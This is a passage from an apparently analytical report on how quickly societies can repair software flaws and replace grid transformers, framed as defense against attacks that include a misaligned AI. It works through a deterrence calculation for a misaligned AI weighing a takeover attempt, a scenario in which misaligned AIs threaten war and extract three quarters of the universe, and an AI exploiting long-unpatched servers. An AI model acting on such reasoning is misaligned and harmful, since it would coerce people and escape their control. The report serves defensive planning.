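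The condition about hacking makes physical defense partly a software problem. A plain filter can't be hacked, but a network of virus sensors can, and possibly so can the power supply that both depend on. Buterin believes that cybersecurity will eventually favor defenders strongly, because developers with good AI tools will find the flaws in their code before they release it. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view, and that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. The defenses in buildings would have to get through that period too, and those that need regular patches would be subject to patching delays.

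Buterin wants people to have their own loyal AI systems that warn them of manipulation, so that the public stays willing to defend itself. He adds that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some people in companies to have them. Kokotajlo replied that nobody in his scenario could supply such a system, because no company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the one doing the persuading. Without such a second-strongest AI, the other two conditions would be hard to meet as well.

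### Deterrence by partial failure

A defense that meets Buterin's lower standard, making partial failure likely, deters an AI only if the AI has enough to lose. Suppose an AI values complete victory at 100, defeat at 0 and its present position at 60 (all invented figures). It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, so defenses that cut this chance from 95 to 50 percent would deter it. But if the AI expects people to shut it down soon and values its position at only 5, even a 10 percent chance of victory is worth taking. Partial defenses therefore deter an AI more effectively the more it values its present position. An AI that is secure in its position could also wait until it was stronger, as Consensus-1 does, so deterrence may only delay an attack.

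*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, explores a closer race. Two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain, and one of them produces an aligned AI. The misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at 10 percent and expect to lose their edge if they wait. They threaten war, then agree to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. The prospect of failure deters them without any filters in buildings, but the concession is enormous. The scenario also assumes somewhat easier alignment and a more competent US government than *AI 2027*, so the closer race alone doesn't explain its milder outcome.

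Physical delay slows everyone in this story. To enforce the deal, the AIs need new chips that can run only the enforcing system, and they estimate that making enough will take nearly a year. For the first few months, governments instead shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, which they can do quickly but at great cost to the economy.

Kokotajlo now favors something closer to the balance of power that Buterin wants. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In excerpts from a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that month (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo called it "terrible" for a monopoly or oligopoly to control AI and said that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders.

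Kokotajlo remains less hopeful about defense itself. Buterin would rather make the world less vulnerable ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every threat. Kokotajlo shares the preference but notes that societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. He thinks that offense generally beats defense in AI, and that international coordination could work anyway. Both agree that if superhuman AI arrived later, there would be more time to develop and install defenses. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

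## How quickly software flaws are really repaired

Both of the views so far treat software as the fast case. The third view separates designing a fix from installing it, and holds that only the design is fast. A programmer may finish a patch within days, but the patch can take months to reach every machine that needs it. If that is right, an AI that writes patches in minutes leaves most of the defense cycle as long as before, and attackers can find plenty of slow defenders on the internet.

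Many security specialists hold some version of this view. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still, because AI has made flaws easier to find but organizations are no more productive at fixing them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that the most advanced AI systems find ordinary flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more than a billion records of flaws on individual machines. Qualys sells patching software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its records are among the most detailed evidence on the subject.

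### One flaw, from first use to the last machine

Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, became public in 2022. Qualys tracked it across more than 6,000 organizations, which averaged about 400 vulnerable machines each. Attackers had been using the flaw for 30 days when it was disclosed. A week after disclosure, the average organization still had the flaw on 79 percent of its vulnerable machines, and after 23 days on 42 percent. About 65 of the 400 machines remained vulnerable after three months and 15 after a year. By then ransomware groups were also exploiting the flaw, which state-backed hackers had used first.

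Qualys measures total exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each one stays vulnerable. The 30 days before disclosure account for about 12,000 machine-days (400 × 30), the next 23 days for 6,200, and the rest of the year for 14,600. Installing a patch everywhere at the moment of disclosure would have avoided at most 63 percent of the total, because the other 37 percent or so had built up before defenders knew there was anything to fix.

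The largest share fell after day 23, when the typical machine was already patched. Faster programming could not have reduced that share. Follina therefore supports the third view, except in the first month, when defenders needed to find the flaw before attackers did.

### The typical machine and the last machine

The most widely quoted figures on patching come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. They cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists in a public catalog. In February 2026 the catalog held 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws published by then, or about one in 200. Organizations fully remediated 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to full remediation rose from 32 to 43 days. The news site CyberScoop reports that the sample included more than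 13,000 organizations and that remediation time was measured from when an organization detected the flaw.

Verizon's median of 43 days is somewhat less than the 60 days that practitioners estimated for a data center. Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records, finds a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to repair, using partly the same data. Each Qualys record describes one flaw on one machine, and the median covers only records that were eventually closed. Verizon's figure describes full remediation by an organization, which presumably means that no affected machine is left. Both figures would be correct for an organization that fixed half its machines by day 9 and the last one on day 43.

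The same difference explains how organizations can close 91 percent of records while fully remediating only 26 percent of flaws. If each machine had an independent 91 percent chance of repair, an organization with 14 affected machines would repair all of them only about 27 percent of the time (0.91 to the power of 14). Repairs are not independent in practice, since an office that neglects one computer tends to neglect the others, but the arithmetic shows how a few unrepaired machines can prevent full remediation even when the average repair rate is high. Those machines matter more than the average to an attacker who needs only one way in.

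Qualys also measures the share of records still open at fixed times after a flaw enters CISA's catalog, which avoids the bias of looking only at completed repairs. Each year in the table runs from November to October.

| Days after listing | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

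Repair was slower at every point in the second year, and by the end it had almost stopped. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 percent, leaving about 47 million records open. Qualys blames old systems, unclear ownership, limits on when staff may change a machine, and machines too critical to disturb. Nobody seems to be working on most of these cases. Some may be harmless because a firewall or another safeguard blocks the attack.

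Among completed repairs, the average time from detection fell from 32 to 23.6 days between the two years, which on its own would give the opposite impression. Such an average can fall simply because the slowest repairs haven't finished yet.

The median time to complete a repair was 9 days in both years, while the number of records rose 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million. Qualys concludes that defenders worked as fast as before but had too much to do, which fits the simple queue described earlier. Verizon also found that the median organization had 50 percent more listed flaws to patch than the year before.

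Qualys describes a near-physical limit on patching by people. In each of four years, between 58 and 64 percent of records were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and more investment. But the number of records that organizations closed within a week rose from roughly 26 million in the first year to 210 million in the fourth. Part of that growth came from wider coverage, and one update can close several records at once. Even so, an eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can do. The pattern looks more like a mixture of machines that update almost automatically and machines that are updated only when someone decides to do it.

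### Laptops and network equipment

Repair times vary by type of system. Qualys examined 52 flaws for which it knew when attacks had begun. On laptops and other machines that people use directly, the median repair time was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million records. These machines usually have automatic patching. For flaws in network equipment and the software that other programs run on, the median was often several months. It was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 days for one in the application server WebLogic, and 232 days for one in the operating system of Cisco's network devices.

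Qualys attributes the difference to limited maintenance windows, the cost of downtime and manual updates. Restarting a central router may disconnect a whole office or force a factory to stop production, while restarting a laptop interrupts only one person.

The average repair time can be much longer than the median, even for a single flaw. Half of the repairs of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used framework for business software, were finished within 49 days, but the average repair took 266 days. Looking only at the median would therefore hide the repairs that took much longer.

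### Attacks that come before the patch

Google's threat researchers publish the best-known series on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. Their average time-to-exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it had fallen to minus 1 day in a sample of 112 exploited flaws. Kutscher (2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant. By that estimate, attackers used these flaws an average of a week before a patch existed.

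One very early attack can make the mean negative even if attackers used most flaws after the patch. If they used nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be minus 7 days. Qualys' set of 52 flaws includes a similarly extreme case, a flaw in the core of Windows that attackers used 182 days before anyone disclosed it. But early use was also common in that set. Attackers used half of the flaws before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure.

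Both samples contain only exploited flaws, which are a minority of all flaws. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys counts 357 (0.74 percent) that were remotely exploitable, had working demonstration code, and were being used by attackers. Defenders who can identify these flaws have a much more manageable job than the totals suggest. Some organizations act before any official warning. In the latest year, they had already fixed 12 percent of the records when CISA listed the flaw, down from nearly 17 percent.

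Patching also doesn't complete the defense if the attacker got in first. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), based on the company's own investigations of attacks during 2025, reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. Break-ins involving one hidden program, Brickstorm, lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher writes that Brickstorm routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. A patch on day 43 keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove one who entered on day 10 and has since made another way in.

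Recovering from an attack has also become harder. Ransomware groups used to encrypt a victim's data, and a victim with good backups could restore it. Mandiant finds that these groups now also attack the backups, the systems that manage user accounts and the software that runs virtual machines. A victim that loses all of these has to rebuild its systems or pay the ransom.

### Why the two figures cannot be subtracted

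Combining the two headline figures into an exposure window of 43 − (−7) = 50 days would have little meaning, because the 43 days are a median and the minus 7 days a mean. The two are easy to confuse, and even the Center for Internet Security calls Verizon's median a mean. Time-to-exploit is also measured from the release of the patch, while Verizon counts from the day an organization detects the flaw on its own systems, which may be before the patch's release or long after it.

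The figures also describe different groups. Google's average covers flaws that attackers used in one year, whereas CISA's catalog also includes flaws from earlier years that organizations are still patching. Time-to-exploit measures when the first known attack on anyone occurred. That attack may hit only a few chosen victims, while the average company faces no attempt until criminals copy the method weeks later, if ever. For most organizations, the actual period of exposure is therefore shorter than subtracting one figure from the other suggests, though it may be longer for the few that interest a capable spy agency.

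A better method compares the time to attack and the time to repair for the same flaw, counting both from the same event. Attackers began using the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, and the average organization took 242 days to repair it, so it was exposed to active attacks for 171 days. Attackers began using the Cisco flaw 30 days before disclosure, and the average repair took 263 days, an exposure of 293 days.

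Qualys made this comparison for all 52 flaws and found that attackers were faster than the average organization in 88 percent of cases, or all but about six. Qualys chose these flaws because their timelines were complete, and it acknowledges that this may favor notorious cases that many researchers had studied. The 88 percent applies to the most dangerous flaws of recent years and would greatly overstate how often attackers are faster for flaws in general.

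### Software that repairs itself, and settings that nobody changes

Some software is easy to patch once a fix exists. Web browsers fetch their own updates, and a cloud provider can repair its service once for all its customers. When Mozilla fixed the flaws that Claude Mythos had found in Firefox, it didn't have to persuade thousands of companies to schedule an outage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that users of such products benefit from the work of large technology companies with little effort of their own. But many companies also run software they wrote themselves or set up in their own way, and they remain responsible for it.

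Companies that move to the cloud still have to fix security flaws. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of companies' outside suppliers. Only 23 percent of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Suppliers fixed half of these problems within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions.

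These problems are probably the purest test of the third view. The remedy is a change of settings that everyone in the field already knows, so nobody has to spend time designing a patch, but making the change can still take most of a year. Weak security in a supplier can also expose its customers, and 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data involved such a third party.

### Firms that patch late

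*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. There are many such firms. The paper cites a UK government survey which found that 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 19 percent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. The share that actually updates within two weeks may be lower, because businesses don't always follow their policies.

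Some of this neglect has been rational. There were too few skilled attackers to attack every vulnerable company, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect them to attack others. Customers whose data leaked often bore much of the cost. Firms therefore tended to spend on security only after an attack.

AI weakens the assumption behind this calculation, because small targets become worth attacking when an attacker no longer needs a skilled person for each one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tested public AI models on a simulated company network. Within eighteen months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. No public model had finished the whole attack when the centre reported in March 2026. The attempts were fairly easy to detect for a defender who was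 watching, but many trailing-edge firms don't have intrusion-detection software.

The patching statistics probably leave out the worst cases. Qualys' records cover only organizations that use a service to scan their machines for flaws. A firm without such a service may never learn that it has something to patch, and its remediation time is not recorded.

### What AI has changed so far

Most of the measurements above describe a period before the strongest AI tools for finding flaws existed. Verizon's data end in November 2025. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), claims that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours". But according to the report itself, attackers in 2025 used AI at many stages, mostly for well-known techniques, and less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observed used a rare one. Kutscher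 doesn't see AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and organizational failures. The decline in patching from 2024 to 2025 therefore can't be explained by attackers' use of AI.

The workload has kept growing since. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 newly published flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026. The increase also affects the people who write the fixes. The Center for Internet Security describes flaw-reporting programs that had to close because of their backlogs, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Maintainers have to work out which reports are real before they can write a patch, so the third view may be too optimistic about the design step for small volunteer projects.

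AI can also help at that stage. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Google used it to find a flaw in the database software SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version was released. This is the best outcome for a defender, because no user has to install a patch. It works only for new code, however, since old code is already on millions of machines.

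It is less clear whether AI can also install repairs safely. In a small experiment reported in *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

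Of the 46 defending agents, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw, while 13 of the 46 attacking agents (28.3 percent) broke in, a statistically significant difference. But only 11 defenders (23.9 percent) patched a flaw and kept their services running throughout, and only 7 (15.2 percent) did both without being broken into. By these stricter standards, the success rates of defense and attack did not differ significantly.

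Of the 25 agents that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. In some cases the patch may not have caused the failure, because the criterion also excluded teams that had broken something else or had repaired the damage later. Still, testing and change control exist to prevent this kind of accident. A company that let such an agent both write patches and decide whether to install them would shorten its defense cycle but have more outages.

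The experiment provides less evidence about the balance between attack and defense. The defenders started with full administrator access, while the attackers had only a network address. Real defenders have a similar advantage and more than 15 minutes, but they also have thousands of machines and users who complain. With 46 agents on each side, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the sides were equal. The defenders' 7 complete successes include matches in which the attacker never found a way in. Newer models would probably do better at both attack and defense, but this trial doesn't show which would improve more.

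Balassone and colleagues conclude that defenders should urgently adopt open-source AI tools; they used and helped to develop one such tool. Qualys wants to automate installation too. Laptops would receive patches automatically under rules that people set in advance. On servers and network equipment, patches would still go through the usual approval, while AI recommended temporary barriers and put them up where it had permission. This division seems sensible, whoever sells the software for it, because it uses AI speed where mistakes do little harm and allows time for approval where they could do more.

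A defense that depends on AI needs the AI to remain available. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An organization that had replaced its patching staff with one of these models would have had to go back to patching at human speed, with fewer people to do it.

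### Where the divide runs

The third view explains delays that a simple contrast between software and hardware would miss. Manufacturing and transport don't account for the median of 232 days for a router or the eight months for a weak password. A misaligned AI that wanted access to computers could attack an old server that no one has patched for a year, rather than a typical laptop that is repaired in nine days. It might also find flaws that no one else knew about.

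Where one company controls every copy of the software, as with a browser or a cloud service, it can install a fix almost everywhere within days, so installation is not inherently slow. The same kinds of flaw remain open for months on equipment whose owners must each find a convenient night to install the fix. Much of the delay comes from how organizations divide responsibility and how much disruption they will accept, so they can reduce it by changing contracts, defaults and rules. Better AI might help indirectly, by making updates reliable enough that fewer people insist on testing them first.

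The view also leaves out manufacturing, which only hardware requires. A company can often patch its servers this week if it is willing to risk an outage, but a utility can't get a new transformer sooner by accepting more risk.

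## Replacing large grid transformers

A utility that orders a large transformer can expect to wait two to three years for it, far longer than organizations usually take to patch even a neglected server. The transformer can weigh hundreds of tons and has to be built and transported, but much of the wait is time in the manufacturer's order queue. And in three US attacks on substations, the utilities restored power within days or avoided a widespread blackout.

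### Why so few transformers are alike

Electricity travels long distances with less loss at high voltage. A generator step-up transformer therefore raises the voltage where electricity leaves a power station, and other large transformers lower it on the way to customers. According to *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, a page from the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS S&T), about 90 percent of the power that Americans use passes through an extra-high-voltage transformer. If such a unit fails and no other can take over its load, power stations can't get electricity to the customers it serves, even if the stations are working normally.

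The heaviest large transformers weigh around 400 tons. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to ARPA-E (2026), the US government's energy research agency. Some of this variety comes from buyers' habits. *Transformer troubles* (Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske) says that US utilities often demand custom components, even small ones, which holds back output.

Large transformers are hard to interchange partly for electrical reasons. Transformers connected in parallel share the load according to their impedance, a measure of how strongly each one opposes the current. A unit with twice the impedance of its neighbors takes only about half its proper share, so a spare with the right voltage may still carry much less than it was built for. ARPA-E lists more flexible designs among the remedies under development.

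### From order to energizing

Before a transformer is built, the buyer specifies it, the manufacturer's engineers draw up the design, and the buyer approves the drawings. The order also has to wait for a production slot. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, describes buyers who commit to purchases years ahead with only rough characteristics and settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. For these buyers, most of the engineering can happen while the order is in the queue, so doing that part faster would not shorten the wait.

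Workers then build the core from special electrical steel, wind the copper coils, assemble the unit and test it. Preparing to move it can take weeks, because states have to study whether their roads and bridges can bear the heaviest loads. At the substation, crews set the transformer on its foundation, refit the parts they removed for transport, treat the oil that insulates and cools it, connect it and test it again. DHS S&T puts transport, installation and energizing at two months or more by conventional methods, and some of that time is on top of the lead time.

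### How long buyers wait

The most widely used figures come from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* (Chopra and Boucher) reports that average lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives separate averages for power transformers and generator step-up units in the first half of 2025.

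| Period | Equipment | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers in general | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers in general | 120 weeks |
| 2024 | Power and generator step-up transformers | About 150 weeks |
| First quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 138 weeks |
| First quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers | 148 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks |
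| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks |

The trade press often gives the last figure as 144. The 150-week figure comes from Schwartz, who also works for Wood Mackenzie. It covers the same large units as the 2025 averages and suggests that their lead times had already peaked. Comparing the 128 weeks for 2025 with only the general figure for 2024 makes the wait appear to be still growing.

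Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* summarizes a later report by the research firm Rystad Energy that supports this. According to the report, lead times in Europe and North America are two to three years, about twice what they were in 2019. Rystad finds that they have largely stopped growing and could begin to shorten within a year.

Some waits are much longer. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gives a range of two to four years and mentions one American factory that quoted five. pv magazine cites PwC analysts who found waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. A Hitachi Energy executive told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units took three to six years, with specialized ones taking longest. These figures describe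 the largest units or the busiest factories. The average wait in mid-2025 was 128 weeks, or 896 days, almost the same as the hypothetical 900-day order used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law.

### Time in the queue and time in the factory

When the queue is short, a large transformer can arrive within about a year. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, drawing on a 2014 government study, reports that American manufacturers delivered in 5 to 12 months in 2010 and foreign ones in 6 to 16 months. In periods of high demand, the wait grew to 18 to 24 months. More recently, the Chinese manufacturer JSHP has delivered transformers for 765-kilovolt lines to the United States within a year, according to Power Peak Digest.

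Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He earns a margin on each sale, which gives him a reason to make buying sound easy, and POWER considers his claims difficult to validate, but his estimate is close to the other figures. All these figures probably include some time for queueing or shipping, so the factory work may take well under a year. If manufacture and delivery take 50 of today's 128 weeks, the other 78 weeks, or 61 percent, are spent waiting in the queue.

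The smaller distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings show how quickly a queue can grow and shrink. Utility trade groups told the US Department of Energy (DOE) that orders which used to take two to four months took 22 to 33 months by 2022. *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports that the average wait fell from a peak of more than 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025. For pole-mounted units, Schwartz attributes the early improvement to utilities that had stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered fewer. Factories had not learned to build transformers in a third of the time, so at least 70 of the 100 weeks were probably backlog. The improvement was also fragile. Wood Mackenzie's average for one common type, the three-phase transformer mounted on a concrete pad, rose from 30 to 46 weeks in a single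 quarter of 2025.

Tarver blames the wait for large units on utilities' purchasing departments, whose approved-supplier lists and qualification rules keep out manufacturers with free capacity. If he is partly right, the third view applies to heavy equipment too, because institutional rules rather than physical limits would cause some of the delay. POWER notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for caution, including testing, cybersecurity and rules on domestic content. A utility that accepted an unfamiliar supplier might save a year or more, but it would still wait about a year.

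A government could also let a damaged utility jump the queue. Some developers already pay a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine. But changing the order of the queue doesn't make the factory any faster. Suppose a factory finishes 40 large transformers a year, each takes 50 weeks to make and deliver, and emergency orders go first (all invented figures). The first emergency customers would wait about a year. With 60 emergency orders, the last customer would wait 78 weeks for a slot and 50 more for the transformer. That 128-week wait is no shorter than today's average, and every ordinary customer would wait longer.

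New factories take too long to build to help with a sudden loss. Siemens Energy was building a transformer plant in North Carolina in August 2025 and expected to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy expects its new plant in Virginia, which it says will be the country's largest for such units, to be running by 2028. In 2024 Schwartz expected shortages to ease across all markets in three to five years, as new capacity opened. Chopra and Boucher write that manufacturers hesitate to expand because a plant can take decades to pay for itself, and the existing ones earn good margins while their order books are full. Manufacturers also lack skilled workers and have trouble getting core steel and copper windings, which can limit output even at a new plant.

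### How many spares a long wait requires

Utilities need more spares when lead times grow. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, gives a first estimate. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Applied to transformers, this becomes:

units on order = losses per year × lead time in years

Suppose four utilities use interchangeable transformers and each loses one a year. With a lead time of 50 weeks, they have an average of 4 × 50/52, or about 3.8, replacements on order. With a lead time of 128 weeks, they have about 9.8. A spare has to fill in for each transformer on order, so the longer lead time multiplies the average number of spares in use by 2.56.

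A stock equal to the average would often run out, because even random failures sometimes come close together. If failures are independent, the four utilities together need 7 spares at a lead time of 50 weeks to have enough at least 95 percent of the time. At 128 weeks they need 15. The required stock grows by a smaller factor than the lead time because the safety margin grows more slowly than the average.

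Utilities need fewer spares if they share them. With a lead time of 128 weeks, the four utilities would need 15 spares in a common pool, compared with 20 (5 each) to reach the same level of safety alone. Sharing therefore appeals to utilities that can't afford large stocks of their own. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, found that the cost of buying and transporting large transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares.

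According to GAO's report, the industry organizes transformer reserves and the Department of Energy supports it. The department had identified ways to help, such as encouraging smaller utilities to join sharing arrangements and working on supply problems, but GAO concluded that it could do more. Sharing is also limited by the variety of designs. There are only 1.3 transformers per design on average, so a neighboring utility's spare may have the wrong voltage or impedance, or be too heavy to bring in quickly. A pool of 15 spares may therefore be unable to cover 15 failures.

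### Many losses at once

These calculations all assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A coordinated attack, by people or by a misaligned AI, would break that assumption, and so could a severe storm. If the four utilities lost 20 transformers in a day, their shared pool of 15 spares would leave five of them unreplaced and nothing for ordinary failures in the following years. Four separate stocks of five would have covered all 20 if each utility had lost five. Sharing therefore saves money partly by leaving the utilities with fewer spares for such an event.

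Routine failure rates also can't show how likely such a day is. A record of four losses a year over decades helps a planner estimate how many transformers wear out, but is almost no help in predicting whether someone will disable 20 on purpose. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) reports that a large urban substation may be able to meet peak demand after losing one or two of its transformers. But utilities have similarly designed their grids around routine failures, generally planning for the loss of single pieces of equipment or of a shared support such as a tower, rather than for damage to many units or the loss of several important sites.

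Little's law also treats the lead time as fixed, but a large batch of emergency orders would lengthen it because factories have little spare capacity. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the United States was short of more than 700 generator step-up transformers in 2025, even without an attack. It expects the shortage to shrink to about 140 by 2030, so the same emergency would probably be easier to handle then.

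### A replacement in less than six days

In March 2012, a group that included DHS S&T, the manufacturer ABB and the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy tested how quickly a ready-made spare transformer could start working. The group had developed a recovery transformer, a set of three smaller units that do the work of one large one and are much easier to move. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013), by an operations manager at CenterPoint, describes the trial.

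The exercise began at 8:05 on a Monday morning at ABB's plant in St. Louis, where workers took the partly assembled transformers out of storage, drained their oil and loaded them onto trailers for the 900-mile journey to Houston. The units were light enough that transport permits took hours rather than weeks. Equipment and oil began arriving in Houston early on Tuesday, and the transformers followed that afternoon. A crew of 35 experienced technicians started assembly on Wednesday, mostly working days of 12 to 14 hours. They were nearly finished by Friday evening and rested before the final checks. A damaged connector delayed them by almost four hours on Saturday, but the units were carrying load at 6:15 p.m., 5 days, 10 hours and 10 minutes after the exercise began.

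The trial shows that installation can be fast when someone has designed for it, though conditions were favorable. The units already existed, and the crew could use an existing foundation. The planners had decided what each trailer would carry and what each technician would do. Nobody had to clear debris, compete with other utilities for trucks and cranes, or repeat the job at a dozen sites. On the other hand, observers from a national laboratory allowed only minimal site preparation, and crews would probably have worked around the clock in a real emergency.

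The units were also only a partial replacement. Their impedance was twice that of the three transformers working beside them, and in the first year they never carried more than half their design load. They were meant to serve until a permanent replacement was ready, and the group tested them for one year because a permanent replacement would take roughly that long. At 2025 lead times, they would have to last about two and a half years.

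According to the team's analysis, the design could stand in for more than 90 percent of the transformers in its voltage class, the most common extra-high-voltage class in the country. This partly solves the problem of spares that don't fit. The team envisioned regional stores of these units, built for local voltages. In late 2013 it was still looking for ways to pass the idea on to the industry.

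### Power restored before or without new transformers

In September 2016, an attack on a rural substation in Utah cut off power to 13,000 customers. Their power was back after a day, but the utility expected to wait at least six months for the damaged transformer to be repaired or replaced, as Behr (2016) reports in *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability*. Meanwhile, the utility used a portable backup transformer that it kept for emergencies, according to E&E News.

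In 2013, an attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose disabled 17 large transformers. The utility, PG&E, prevented a widespread blackout in Silicon Valley by sending power through another station and asking power plants in the region to produce more. Its crews repaired the damage and returned the substation to service after 27 days, according to the local newspaper Morgan Hill Life (2014). Installing 17 new transformers would have taken much longer, so Metcalf is evidence about rerouting and repair, not replacement.

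There was no such easy way around the damage in Moore County, North Carolina, where about 45,000 customers lost power in December 2022 after attacks on two substations. The outages began shortly after 7 p.m. on a Saturday, and almost all households had power again by 5 p.m. the next Wednesday, just under four days later (WFDD, 2022). Duke Energy (2022) says that its crews worked around the clock, tried several repairs in parallel and replaced several large pieces of equipment, finishing a day earlier than it had first estimated. Since nobody can order and receive such equipment within four days, the company must have had replacements in stock or obtained them from someone who did.

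In each case the damage was limited to one or two sites, and the utility could draw on an intact grid, a spare or outside help. If many regions suffered similar damage in the same week, they would compete for the same portable transformers, heavy trailers and experienced crews. The three recoveries are therefore good evidence that power would return within days of a local attack, but only weak evidence that it would do so after a national one.

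### What the lead time does to an outage

The lead time for a new transformer determines the length of an outage only if rerouting, repair and spares all fall short. Even then, a lasting shortage of transformers doesn't usually leave all the affected customers without power for years.

Suppose a region has ten identical transformers, any of which can supply any customer, and needs eight at the daily peak and five at night (these figures are also invented). If it loses two, nobody loses power. If it loses five, it can supply everyone at night but meet only five eighths of peak demand, so the utility has to ration electricity in the daytime. Two portable spares would raise this to seven eighths, leaving cuts at busy hours for the 128 weeks until new transformers arrived, or for less time if customers reduced their demand. If the region lost all ten, the two spares would meet only a quarter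 of peak demand, and the operator would have to choose which hospitals, water pumps and homes to connect.

Real grids are less flexible than this because some towns depend on a single substation and some customers can't be supplied by another route. In those places, losing one transformer can cause a long blackout if there is no suitable spare, even if many spare units exist elsewhere.

The lead time also matters after power is restored. A region that has used its spares and is running seven transformers instead of ten can no longer lose one, whether to a routine failure or another attack, without cutting off more customers. Unless the utility finds other spares, the region remains vulnerable until the new transformers are running, which takes more than two years at current lead times.

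## Industrial equipment and chip fabrication

Unlike transformers, most heavy machines need a computer, which opens their valves, sets their speed and stops them when something goes wrong. A remote attacker who wants to wreck such a machine usually has to go through that computer, so the years needed to replace the machine matter only if the protection around the software fails. The computers also need chips, and chip plants take years to build.

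### Industrial controllers

An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that runs a machine or one stage of a process. Many times a second, it reads sensors, compares the readings with its instructions and sends commands to motors, valves or switches. In a power station, for example, a controller may cut the steam supply when a turbine spins too fast. Operators watch many controllers from a control room. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, or OT, to distinguish it from office computers.

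Owners tend to keep controllers for as long as the machinery those controllers run. Course notes from LMU give the operating life of such systems as 10 to 30 years, often longer than the manufacturer supports them. Once support ends, there may be no one to write a patch for a newly found flaw, so the design step, which is usually quick in a software repair, may never happen.

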